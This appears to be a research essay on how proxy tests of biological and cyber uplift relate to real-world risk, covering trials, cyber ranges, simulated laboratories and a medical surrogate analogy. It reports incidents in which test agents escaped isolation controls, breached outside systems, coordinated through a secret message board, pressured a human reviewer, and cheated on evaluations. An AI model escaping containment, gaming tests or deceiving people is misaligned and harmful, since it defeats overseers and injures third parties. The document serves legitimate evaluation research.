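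A trial can't easily detect whether a model helps experts if they can already do the task. Anthropic reports that specialists could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios, which leaves little room for a model to raise their success rate. A trial would be more informative with people who have most but not all of the necessary skills, such as biologists working just outside their field.

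The case for studying novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose that one person in a million would attempt an attack in a country of 300 million people, 200,000 of whom have biology doctorates. There would be about 300 attempts by people without a doctorate and 0.2 by people with one. An expert's chance of success would have to be 1,500 times a novice's for the two groups to pose equal danger.

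The argument then depends on how small the novice's chance is. If it is one in 100,000 and the expert's is one in 20, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.003 from novices and 0.01 from experts. If AI then multiplies the novice's chance by ten and doubles the expert's, the figures become 0.03 and 0.02, and novices become the larger danger. No laboratory trial could detect the tenfold increase in the novice's chance, because nearly every novice would fail with or without AI.

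This example assumes that both groups are equally willing, and its division into two groups is too simple. I think science graduates are the most important group to test, because they far outnumber people with doctorates and are far more capable than most beginners. Among participants in the laboratory trials so far, Active Site's undergraduates come closest to this group, but they were still beginners at lab work.

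### A crossover trial for experts

No published trial appears to compare experts' laboratory work with and without a model. Anthropic says it is supporting longer studies of tacit knowledge and laboratory skill.

The gap exists partly because experts differ so much. A trial with 20 virologists could find a difference between its groups because one contained more people with decades of experience. A crossover trial avoids this by comparing each expert with themselves. Every participant does two tasks of similar difficulty, one with the internet alone and one with the internet and AI. Half start with AI and half without, so that practice and fatigue affect both conditions equally.

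How much this helps depends on ρ, the correlation between a person's results on the two tasks. A crossover trial needs (1 − ρ)/2 times as many participants as a trial that puts people in separate groups, for the same precision. If ρ is 0.8, that is a tenth as many, so 20 experts could give the same precision as 200. Even if the two results are uncorrelated, it needs half as many, because everyone supplies data for both conditions.

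The design has a weakness that matters particularly for AI, because people who start with a model may learn something from it that they use in the second task. This would make AI look less helpful than it is. Choosing tasks that require different knowledge reduces this problem but makes it harder to match their difficulty. Zhang and colleagues' alternating design has a similar risk.

A crossover trial might also miss the help that matters most to an expert. If each participant lacks a different piece of knowledge, only a few will need their missing piece for a standard pair of tasks, and the average effect will be small. Researchers could ask participants beforehand what they do not know and choose harmless tasks that require it. The trial would then measure help with each person's own gap in knowledge, but the result would no longer describe experts' work in general.

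### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic sets two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make or obtain known weapons with catastrophic potential and then use them. CB-2 concerns more capable groups, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, and novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

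The division lets Anthropic use different evidence for each. In April it assigned VCT, the long virology tasks and the protocol trial to known weapons. It assigned the scenario trial to novel weapons, along with an RNA sequence design task that the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics had already given to 57 specialists. Mythos Preview's average score on that task was in the specialists' top quarter but below the best of them. Anthropic treats this skill as necessary but not sufficient for CB-2. It also uses specialists' ratings for both thresholds. It counts a median rating of 2 as a meaningful sign of CB-1, but for a sign of CB-2, at least a third of the specialists, and no fewer than three, must give a 4.

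The protocol trial covers the kind of weapon described in CB-1, but its participants had doctorates, while CB-1 concerns people with a first degree. The trial can still help rule out danger, because if PhD-level biologists with the model cannot write a working protocol, people with a first degree presumably can't either. But success in the trial is weak evidence of the danger CB-1 describes, since a biologist may benefit from advice that a less experienced person could not follow.

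By September 2026, Anthropic no longer needed to settle that question for each model. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities and applies the corresponding safeguards. It argues that the model falls short of CB-2 by comparing it with the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 performed only modestly differently across the tests and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying. Anthropic argues that these weaknesses limit the model's ability to replace scarce human expertise.

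Replacing an expert is a higher standard than helping one. Anthropic acknowledged in April that, on a very literal reading of CB-2, many models already gave "significant help" by making skilled people more productive, and said it would probably revise the wording. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons. The change is defensible because a threshold that any productivity tool could cross would not identify dangerous models. But a model could now save an expert team a lot of time without reaching CB-2.

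The two thresholds also leave out experts who want to make a known weapon. CB-1 describes less skilled users making known weapons, and CB-2 describes skilled users making novel ones. Anthropic said in April that it was uncertain how much Mythos Preview might speed up weapons work by people who already had the expertise. The safeguards for CB-1 partly close this gap, because they block an expert's dangerous requests as well as a novice's. But they don't apply to users Anthropic has exempted, and trained biologists have the best reasons to ask for an exemption.

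## Getting materials and staying undetected

The trials with novices and biologists begin after someone else has solved several practical problems. A real attacker would need money, premises, equipment, controlled materials and perhaps a team. They would also have to keep the work secret for months and then deliver the weapon. Exam questions cover almost none of this, and planning trials cover it only in written plans. Even Active Site's trial, the most realistic so far, gave participants a stocked laboratory. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the trial excluded acquiring materials and setting up infrastructure, and they warn against concluding that participants could have established a working laboratory by themselves.

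### Do these steps stop most attempts?

Many sceptics think that getting materials and staying undetected are real obstacles to causing harm. Ho and Berg quote virologists who describe the necessary laboratories as "expensive to assemble and operate, and difficult to acquire without being noticed". A bigger budget and a larger team make the work easier but also give outsiders more to notice.

Secrecy can damage the work itself because leaders of a secret programme have to take their subordinates' results on trust, according to Eukaryote Writes Blog's summary of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book on past weapons programmes. Aum Shinrikyo had this problem despite its wealth, and its staff reported false results. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, estimates that the cult spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation,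 on weapons of mass destruction. The report assumes a budget of $10,000 to $1 million for one to five people working alone.

As with expertise, people have predicted too early that these obstacles would disappear. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) quotes a 2003 article that said the home molecular laboratory was "not far off", and calls it a myth that amateur biology could equip terrorists. According to Homeland Security News Wire, a July 2026 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* still found many hurdles to developing a biological weapon with AI, but an expert it quoted expected the risk to be much higher a year later unless someone intervened.

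The rarity of attacks supports the sceptics less than it seems to. Righetti writes that the usual explanation is technical difficulty, which also discourages people from trying. If hardly anyone tries, the absence of successful attacks is little evidence of how often each obstacle would stop someone who did.

People who worry more about AI can reply, as Ho and Berg note, that many people already have access to suitable laboratories. Someone who works in one doesn't have to pay for premises or equipment. Righetti's model includes about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, and he estimates about 20% of them could make a virus in a laboratory without AI. For such people, much of what the laboratory trials left out is not an obstacle.

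This reply answers only part of the objection. Colleagues and safety officers would still see what a person with lawful access does in the laboratory, and that person would still have to deliver the weapon. Righetti takes a position between the two sides, rating the acquisition of materials as a medium obstacle and the laboratory work as a hard one. Many of the experts he interviewed doubted that any single step would stop every attempt, and described several imperfect barriers instead.

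### The risk-chain model

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, use a simple model to ask whether many weak actors or a few powerful ones pose the greater biological risk. In the model, weak actors greatly outnumber strong ones, and an actor must pass every step in a chain. The chance of passing each step rises with the actor's "power" along an S-shaped curve.

The number of steps can determine whether weak or strong actors account for more successes. Suppose there are 100 weak actors for every strong one, and the steps are independent. A weak actor passes each step 50% of the time, and a strong actor 95% of the time. With ten steps, the 100 weak actors would average about 0.1 successes in total and the strong actor about 0.6. With three steps, the weak actors would average 12.5 and the strong actor about 0.9.

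Sandberg and Nelson also find that a powerful actor is the more likely culprit when the chain of steps is long, but that weaker actors can quickly become the more likely culprits as the number of steps falls. A proxy that covers only three of ten steps can therefore lead evaluators to overestimate novices' share of the danger. It would be a better guide if AI or other technology had made the other seven steps easy.

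### What the omitted steps do to uplift

Suppose AI raises the success rate at a tested step from 20% to 80%, and the omitted steps together succeed 5% of the time. Overall success then rises from 1% (0.20 × 0.05) to 4% (0.80 × 0.05). If the omitted steps succeeded only 0.5% of the time, overall success would rise from 0.1% to 0.4%. The omitted steps hold down the absolute risk, but the uplift is fourfold in both cases.

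Even if sceptics are right that most attempts would fail, AI could therefore still make a substantial difference. But a developer that knows only the ratio cannot tell whether AI has added three successes per hundred attempts or three per thousand.

The ratio stays the same only if AI does not affect the omitted steps. If AI also doubled the combined success rate on those steps to 10%, overall success would reach 8%, an eightfold uplift. A test of the first step alone would show only a fourfold uplift. Using AI could also make the omitted steps harder, because developers monitor accounts for suspicious use. If monitoring cut the success rate on those steps to 2.5%, overall success would be 2%, a twofold uplift.

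AI might also change how many people attempt an attack. Righetti considers a future model that enables an additional 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps people write satisfactory attack plans. He assumes the share of capable graduates who try would double. He estimates that, without new safeguards, the annual probability that a lone attacker or very small group causes an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%.

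The number of people able to carry out the work rises about elevenfold in this scenario, but the probability of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try than biologists with doctorates. Six specialists and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave somewhat lower median estimates, in which the risk rises from 0.1% to 0.6%. All of these figures are very uncertain, and Righetti's 90% range for the risk with AI runs from 0.15% to 13%. The model is therefore more useful for finding out which assumptions matter than for predicting attacks.

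### When the same people fail at both

Multiplying the average success rates also assumes that people who pass the tested step are as likely as anyone else to manage the other steps. Suppose that, out of 1,000 people, 200 pass the tested step without AI and 50 could manage all the other steps. AI enables three-quarters of the people who would have failed the tested step to pass it, so 800 now pass. The overall uplift depends on how many of the 50 could have passed the tested step without AI.

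| Of the 50, number who pass the tested step without AI | Overall successes without AI | Overall successes with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 38 | 19 times |
| 10 | 10 | 40 | 4 times |
| 42 | 42 | 48 | 1.1 times |

A test of the single step would show fourfold uplift in all three cases. In the last case, people who lack the tested skill mostly lack everything else they need too, so helping them with one step rarely leads to success. Sandberg and Nelson's model suggests a similar pattern, because in it the same power helps an actor at every step. *Who Should We Fear More* also reports that, in the model, actors are limited mainly by the hardest step. If the proxy leaves out that step, most people who can complete it will not need AI for the easier step that the proxy tests.

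The first row describes people who have money, premises or a laboratory but lack one kind of knowledge. Lawful access is worrying because there may be such people, and for them a test of the single step greatly understates the uplift. The last row has by far the most successes without AI, so low uplift does not mean low danger.

No published trial appears to measure whether the people who can equip a lab well are also the ones who can do the experiment without AI. Researchers could start with a harmless project in which participants plan and equip a bench for ordinary biology on a fixed budget, then do the experiment. If they were the same people, the true uplift from AI would probably be lower than the experiment alone suggested.

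### Planning exercises and supplier audits

Evaluators have tested acquisition mainly by asking for plans, as RAND and Anthropic did. Ho and Berg think Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 may have partly covered access to infrastructure, but they point out that planning is quite different from acquiring anything. A grader can judge whether a plan looks plausible, but cannot tell from the trial how a supplier or the police would have reacted.

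Righetti's scenario has the same weakness. He defines its laboratory threshold by a randomised trial but its operational threshold by an expert panel's opinion of written plans. The evidence for the operational steps would therefore be much weaker, even though a mistake there could change the overall risk just as much.

An audit of suppliers tests their real behaviour. In the best-known example, a *Guardian* reporter ordered parts of the smallpox genome by mail in 2006, as The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* recounts. The purchase exposed a weakness in a then-unregulated industry, but one order cannot show how often suppliers would have caught such requests, and it is weak evidence about suppliers now. The article also stresses that ordering components is only one step in a difficult task.

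Companies have since adopted voluntary checks. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces these to the synthesis of poliovirus in 2002, after which private groups developed screening software for DNA suppliers. Sentinel Bio, which also helped fund Active Site's trial, sets goals for 2030, rather than reporting audit results, in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

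An estimate of risk needs both an audit, which can help estimate how strong an obstacle is, and a planning trial, which can suggest how much AI changes people's attempts to get past it. Even a good audit would not measure uplift, because it does not compare people with and without AI.

An evaluator also can't treat the result of an audit as a fixed probability of stopping an attacker, because a stronger barrier may lead attackers to give up or change their plans. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* makes a similar criticism of a 2006 government assessment, concluding that probability trees alone are not enough to model terrorism. The 5% in the illustrative calculation has the same limitation.

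### The US rules on synthetic DNA

Until recently, the obstacle at this step depended largely on suppliers' goodwill. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who heads a company that sells synthetic DNA, calls the industry's screening "largely an honor system". He points out that responsible suppliers pay for screening and can lose business to companies that skip it. His company would benefit if its competitors had to pay for the same checks, but the problem is still real.

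On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a policy that makes the checks compulsory for part of the market. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that people and organisations receiving federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen orders with verified software, check customers' identities, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will set the standards and test suppliers' defences. Researchers can lose federal funding for up to five years for violations, which can also count against the whole institution.

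The policy takes effect in stages and will be fully in force in October 2027. It does not cover privately funded buyers, though suppliers may choose to apply the same checks to everyone. NTI wants Congress to extend the requirement to the whole market. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that US requirements could also spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers want access to American customers.

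*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the policy, includes comments from two specialists who welcomed it with reservations. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but was unsure whether NIST would get the money for the work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University called screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

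Under the policy, the obstacle a proxy should represent will depend more on who the attacker is. A biologist with a federal grant already has the laboratory that a novice lacks, but will face verified checks on orders and an institution with more to lose. This weakens the argument that lawful access removes the practical obstacles. For someone outside the federal system, how much changes depends on whether suppliers extend the checks to all customers. A trial that supplies the DNA will leave out an obstacle that is stronger than before for the biologist, but perhaps about as strong as before for the outsider.

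Such a trial could still give the right uplift ratio. Suppose screening halves the chance of completing all the omitted steps in the first example, from 5% to 2.5%. Overall success would be 0.5% without AI and 2% with it, so the uplift would remain fourfold. But screening would become more valuable as models improve, because it would prevent two successes per hundred attempts when attackers have AI, compared with half a success when they don't.

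AI executives made a similar argument in their June 2026 open letter on DNA screening. They warned that the knowledge barriers that have kept people from obtaining biological weapons may "meaningfully erode" (quoted in The Decoder). If that happens, controls on materials will have to prevent more of the attacks that lack of knowledge used to prevent.

A developer can count this obstacle when it estimates risk, but it should say which attackers the DNA screening checks cover and when it made the estimate. The checks announced in 2026 were not in force during the 2025 trials, and a future administration could weaken them. If that happened, a model that had seemed acceptable partly because of screening could become more dangerous without changing, and repeating the capability tests would not reveal the increased danger.

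## How faithful simulated networks and laboratories are

Cyber tests usually leave out defenders. A company under attack may have software that raises alarms, staff who investigate them, and administrators who fix a weakness before an intruder can use it. Most practice networks have none of these, so a model can act recklessly without being stopped. How well its score predicts success in real attacks depends on how often defenders would have stopped it.

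### From puzzles to defended networks

Testers can choose between roughly four levels of realism.

| Test | What it adds | What it still leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated puzzle | One technical skill, with an automatic score | Combining skills, and any kind of defence |
| Single vulnerable machine | Finding a flaw in a working computer and taking control of it | Moving between machines, and any kind of defence |
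| Multi-step range | A long attack across a network, in which later steps depend on earlier ones | Patching, human response, and a penalty for setting off alarms |
| Range with active defenders | People or software that can notice the attack and stop it | The habits and distractions of real staff |

*AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of open practice networks, is based on the premise that a realistic attack is a chain of operations, which puzzles and single flaws can't reproduce. Test scores support this premise. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the best model solved all six of AISI's longest puzzles every time but completed its simulated corporate network in only 6 of 10 attempts.

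Cyber ranges vary a lot in difficulty. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about half of its range challenges in 2025. But no model completed AISI's corporate network until April 2026. A claim that a model can complete a cyber range therefore means little without a description of the range.

Even a difficult range differs from a real network in ways that mostly help the attacker. Its builders plant a chain of weaknesses, so a route to the end exists, and nobody patches it during the attack. The lack of everyday employee traffic could help or hinder the attacker, because that traffic would give an intruder more to search through but also provide cover. Adding active defenders would fix the largest omissions, though defenders who know about the test may be more alert than staff on a normal working day.

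### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the range has four subnetworks and about 20 machines, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. The attacker starts with access to the network, so the range does not test getting in.

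AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the first complete attack, in April 2026. In May AISI added results for a newer version of the same model and for GPT-5.5. The table also includes "Cooling Tower", a second range that simulates an industrial control system.

| Model | Completed The Last Ones | Average steps out of 32 | Completed Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
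| Claude Opus 4.6 | Never | 16 | Never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 attempts | 22 | Never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | – | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | – | Never |

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would do at least this much better by chance about 18% of the time. Its success on Cooling Tower is a further sign of improvement. For GPT-5.5, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives an earlier result of 2 in 10, which is too close to the later 3 in 10 to suggest a real change.

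The April version's three complete attacks raise its average number of steps. They account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its seven failed attempts averaged only about 18 steps each, not much more than Opus 4.6's average. This pattern would fit a bottleneck in the middle of the attack that the newer model sometimes gets past, although an average can also hide attempts that stopped at very different points. AISI points out that the number of steps a model completes before stalling does not show whether it lacked the technical skill for the next step or could not sustain a long plan.

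AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once someone has gained access. It says it cannot be sure that the model could attack well-defended systems, because the ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools and there is no penalty for triggering an alert.

Other features of the test make models look weaker than they are. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and performance was still improving at that limit. AISI puts the cost of a full attempt with Opus 4.6 at about $85, so an attacker could afford many. If each attempt had a 30% chance of success, five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. However, a failed attack on a real company may lead it to change its passwords and fix the weakness, while testers can reset a range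 between attempts.

The Cooling Tower results show that failing a range does not prove a model is safe. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary computer network that precedes the industrial equipment, so its failure was little evidence about whether it could attack such equipment. By May, the newer version had completed the whole range. Anyone who had used the April result to rule out this kind of attack would have had to reverse that decision within weeks, before Anthropic released a new model.

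### What defenders would change

A small chance of detection at each step can add up over a long attack. Suppose a model completes an undefended 32-step range 60% of the time, and defenders have a fixed, independent chance of noticing and stopping it at each step.

| Chance that defenders stop the attack at each step | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 5% | 12% |
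| 10% | 2% |

These numbers probably overstate the protection, because a model that faces no penalty for being noticed has no reason to avoid detection. If alarms had consequences, the model might use slower and less conspicuous methods. Many real alarms also go unanswered until the damage is done. Researchers can't estimate either effect on an undefended range, so they can't apply a standard discount to convert a score on The Last Ones into a success rate against a defended network.

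Some evidence suggests that avoiding detection is a separate skill. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that average success on long attack scenarios rose from 27% to 59%, while the score on evasion tasks rose only from 51% to 52%. If that pattern holds more widely, a simulated network without alarms would show a large improvement even if the newer model was just as likely to get caught. This is an early indication at best, because Irregular had only 22 short tasks across evasion and two other subjects.

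AISI announced in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. It repeated the plan in May, and in July it wrote that its ranges still lacked active defenders. As of late October 2026, no post title on AISI's blog mentioned a result from a defended range.

During a two-week exercise, AISI staff used several models to look for mistakes in a test copy of the institute's own research platform, which it describes as a defended cloud environment. AISI reports that they found several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Nobody had planted these mistakes, so the exercise is good evidence that models can help find weaknesses in a professionally run system. But the models were working with the people responsible for the platform, and the exercise did not test whether the models could act unnoticed.

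Irregular's FrontierCyber test also has no planted flaws. The model gets current, off-the-shelf software or hardware and a goal, with no guarantee that the goal can be reached. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any in the hardest group, and Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which are systems configured to resist intrusion.

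OpenAI's own account goes further. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that the model broke completely out of a browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system, and it concludes that Astra meets its "Critical" threshold for cyber security. The two accounts may differ because the tests used different targets or because OpenAI put more effort into eliciting Astra's abilities. In one of Irregular's case studies, for instance, the tester had switched off the browser protection that OpenAI says Astra escaped.

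Neither result settles how well a model would do against defenders. Hardening a system reduces its weaknesses but doesn't mean anyone is watching it for attacks. A model could be excellent at finding unknown flaws in hardened software and still get caught when it uses them on a live network.

### When agents under test reached real systems

In July 2026, several OpenAI models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet during internal cyber tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had designed this route for them, so the incident refutes one version of the sceptical objection to ranges, that their planted weaknesses and guaranteed route make the results nearly meaningless.

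An unreleased research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and running with reduced safeguards, was mainly responsible for the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents had also reached other outside systems. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers to a security test, while METR concluded in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. In either case, the models were trying to do well on a test, so the incident is evidence of ability rather than of a wish to do damage.

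Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the report by METR and the research group Redwood Research focuses on how agents cooperated through a secret message board. METR counted about 700 agents that joined the attack. AISI's published range scores describe single attempts, so they could understate what a large group of agents can do together. An attacker with enough computing power might be able to use such a group.

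Anthropic disclosed similar incidents. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during tests the company had set up incorrectly. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) then reported that two outside testers had found models from both companies trying to compromise third-party systems, sometimes successfully.

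One of those testers was AISI, whose *Incident Report* (2026) is especially useful because it includes the runs without incident. It covers 122 attempts at a cyber challenge by seven models. In 10 attempts, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of a closed environment.

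The most serious attempts failed. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the person reviewing the code, who refused. This fits the sceptical view, because human judgement blocked an attack that no undefended range would have stopped. But AISI writes that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

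Leaving people out of a simulated network can also make it harder to attack than a real one. Although no one is there to catch the attacker, there is also no one to deceive, so a model that is good at persuading people could score lower.

The timing of AISI's response shows why a range should reflect how quickly security staff act as well as whether they are present. The agents' unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July, then stopped all the runs within about an hour. A range whose defenders respond instantly would therefore overstate the protection AISI had at the time, and one with no defenders would leave out a response that eventually worked.

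### Why a real breach does not validate a range

The incidents show that current models can break into some real systems even when no one has planted a way in. But an agent that can choose among many targets needs only one weak one, so the incidents don't establish how often models would succeed against a particular defended target.

If an agent had an independent 3% chance of breaking into each of 100 organisations, it would get into at least one about 95% of the time, though any given organisation would keep it out 97% of the time. The 95% figure matters if the threat model is a criminal who will accept any victim, and the 97% figure matters if it is an attack on one power company.

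The defences in these incidents also had known gaps. According to Axios, OpenAI missed several warning signs in the preceding weeks. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that the safeguards OpenAI uses on released products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. AISI was not monitoring its test as it ran. Success under these conditions supports AISI's claim about weakly defended networks much more than any claim about well-defended ones.

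Validating a range for defended targets would require showing that models with higher range scores also do better against defenders. The incidents can't show this because they involved only a few models, all highly capable, and a weaker model might have either failed or succeeded against the same targets. The incidents also don't show whether stealth improves with the rest of a model's ability. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune that the agent had been somewhat cautious, which is a reason not to assume that models will be as noisy on real networks as they can be without penalty on a range.

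Undefended ranges may therefore still overstate the danger to well-defended organisations, but this objection is no longer convincing for poorly defended ones. The objection also matters less when a well-elicited model fails, because defenders would usually make the same attack harder. But the leading models now complete AISI's ranges at least some of the time, and AISI expects undefended ranges to soon be too easy to distinguish between the strongest models.

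### Building a laboratory from old records

Laboratories are harder to simulate faithfully than networks. A simulated network, or cyber range, can run the same software as a real company, so much of what happens in it is real. But a computer can't run a biological experiment, so the results in a simulated laboratory have to come from another source.

*TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) takes its tasks from the records of real laboratories. Wan and Zhu considered about 375 sources, including open notebooks, published papers and raw instrument data, and made 52 tasks, 20 of them in the life sciences. Each task gives the model only what the laboratory knew at a chosen point in the record, and the laboratory's later findings are the hidden answer. The model has to design its own experiments, run them within a limited budget and submit a report of its conclusions.

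A second AI model simulates the laboratory. If the real laboratory ran the requested experiment, this model looks up the recorded result. Otherwise, it runs a small program that Wan and Zhu wrote from the laboratory's data, which can estimate results for nearby conditions. A third model grades the report against the hidden answer.

The records make the simulated laboratory much more accurate. When an ordinary language model simulated the laboratory from only a description of the task, 41% of its answers differed from the real results. Giving it the raw records reduced this to 14%, and the full system reduced it to 2%. In a stricter check, Wan and Zhu hid some recorded results and rebuilt the programs without them. The median error was 0.74% for conditions between recorded ones and 2.47% for conditions outside the recorded range. These results are impressive, but they cover only a handful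 of tasks and conditions close to those the laboratories had already tried.

### Leaked answers and refused experiments

A simulated laboratory inflates a model's score if it gives away part of the answer. It may make the score too low if it doesn't allow an experiment that a real laboratory could run, because the model loses a legitimate way to find the answer. In TwinLab-Bench, the grading model marks a run invalid if it finds either problem, or if a result contradicts earlier results or the laws of physics in a way that affects the score. About 5% of runs were invalid, and Wan and Zhu repeated them.

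Wan and Zhu also checked the simulated laboratory's 7,808 replies from 831 runs. A script picked out 79 replies that contained parts of the hidden answer not explained by the model's requests. A separate grading model judged these, along with 162 replies in which the laboratory had read the inner workings of its own programs and 100 chosen at random. Wan and Zhu then examined every flagged reply. They found one leak that the grading model had missed and one requested observation that the simulation did not cover, both in runs that scored zero.

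The audit is more thorough than most, but it would miss some leaks. The script could miss a hint phrased in unusual words, and finding no leaks in a random sample of 100 replies is compatible with a leak rate of up to about 3%. A 3% rate would mean more than 200 leaks among the roughly 7,500 replies that the script and the check on program access did not select.

Other tests make widespread leakage less likely. Two models that were not allowed to run experiments passed none of 33 tasks. Wan and Zhu also changed the true cause of the problem in 11 tasks without changing anything the model saw at the start. In 8 of the 10 cases that gave a clear result, the model's conclusion matched the new cause. A model repeating an answer from its training data would have given the old one.

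Cyber ranges need the same two checks. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. Faulty instructions can have the opposite effect, and AISI's incident report describes some runs in which they led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. AISI now plans more checks that tasks can be solved in the intended way.

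### What the simulated laboratory leaves out

The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 45.0 out of 100 on TwinLab-Bench. Wan and Zhu also replayed the original laboratories' successful experiments, which averaged 97.8. The difference does not measure how far the model is from a human scientist, because the replay already contained the solution and Wan and Zhu did not give the tasks to scientists who had never seen the answers.

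The results suggest a problem with judging ability from written plans. Wan and Zhu asked Claude Opus 5.5 to write a plan before each run, then compared it with what the model did. The model earned 87% of the available marks where the plan contained the right decision in full, and still earned 62% where the plan did not mention it. A grader who saw only the plan would have missed much of what the model later did correctly. The plan could also look better than the work, because Opus 5.5 sometimes ran the right experiment and then misread the result.

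TwinLab-Bench tests experimental judgement but not physical skill. When the model requests a measurement, the simulated laboratory performs it competently, with about as much random variation as the original laboratory had, whereas a beginner might contaminate the sample or use the wrong amount without noticing. The test also has no human user. Its tasks come from ordinary research, so they do not correspond to the bottlenecks in any particular threat model.

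The same approach could still help explain results from real laboratories, such as the cloning failures in Active Site's trial, many of which came from unworkable choices. Researchers could build a similar simulation from the trial's notebooks and have new beginners face the same decisions with a newer model. This would cheaply test whether better models prevent those mistakes, and researchers could then use laboratory time to measure how often people with a workable plan succeed.

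## How medicine validates substitute outcomes

Finding out whether a drug saves lives can require following thousands of patients for years, so medical researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint in place of the outcome that matters to patients. For example, they may use blood pressure as a surrogate for heart attacks, or tumour shrinkage as a surrogate for survival. Medicine has a great advantage over the testing of dangerous AI capabilities, because researchers can eventually count the deaths and check whether the surrogate was misleading.

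### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that people with irregular ventricular rhythms have almost four times the usual risk of dying from heart complications. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppress the extra beats, so doctors hoped they would also prevent deaths. The US Food and Drug Administration approved both drugs although no trial had tested whether patients lived longer. The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking them by April 1989 (Maloney, 1989, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*).

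A US government institute sponsored the trial in Maloney's title to test whether the hope was justified. According to Veeva's record, 27 clinical centres began enrolling heart attack patients in June 1987. Doctors first gave each patient a drug openly and kept only those whose extra beats it suppressed. They then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting which.

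After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch (1991). The drugs multiplied the death rate by about 2.4. Sudden deaths, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, numbered 43 on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs in April 1989, when interim figures showed the danger. They continued testing a third drug, moricizine, and later found that it also increased the risk of death.

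Every patient in the comparison had already responded to a drug, so a failure to suppress the extra beats can't explain this result. The drugs caused deaths even though they corrected the measurement.

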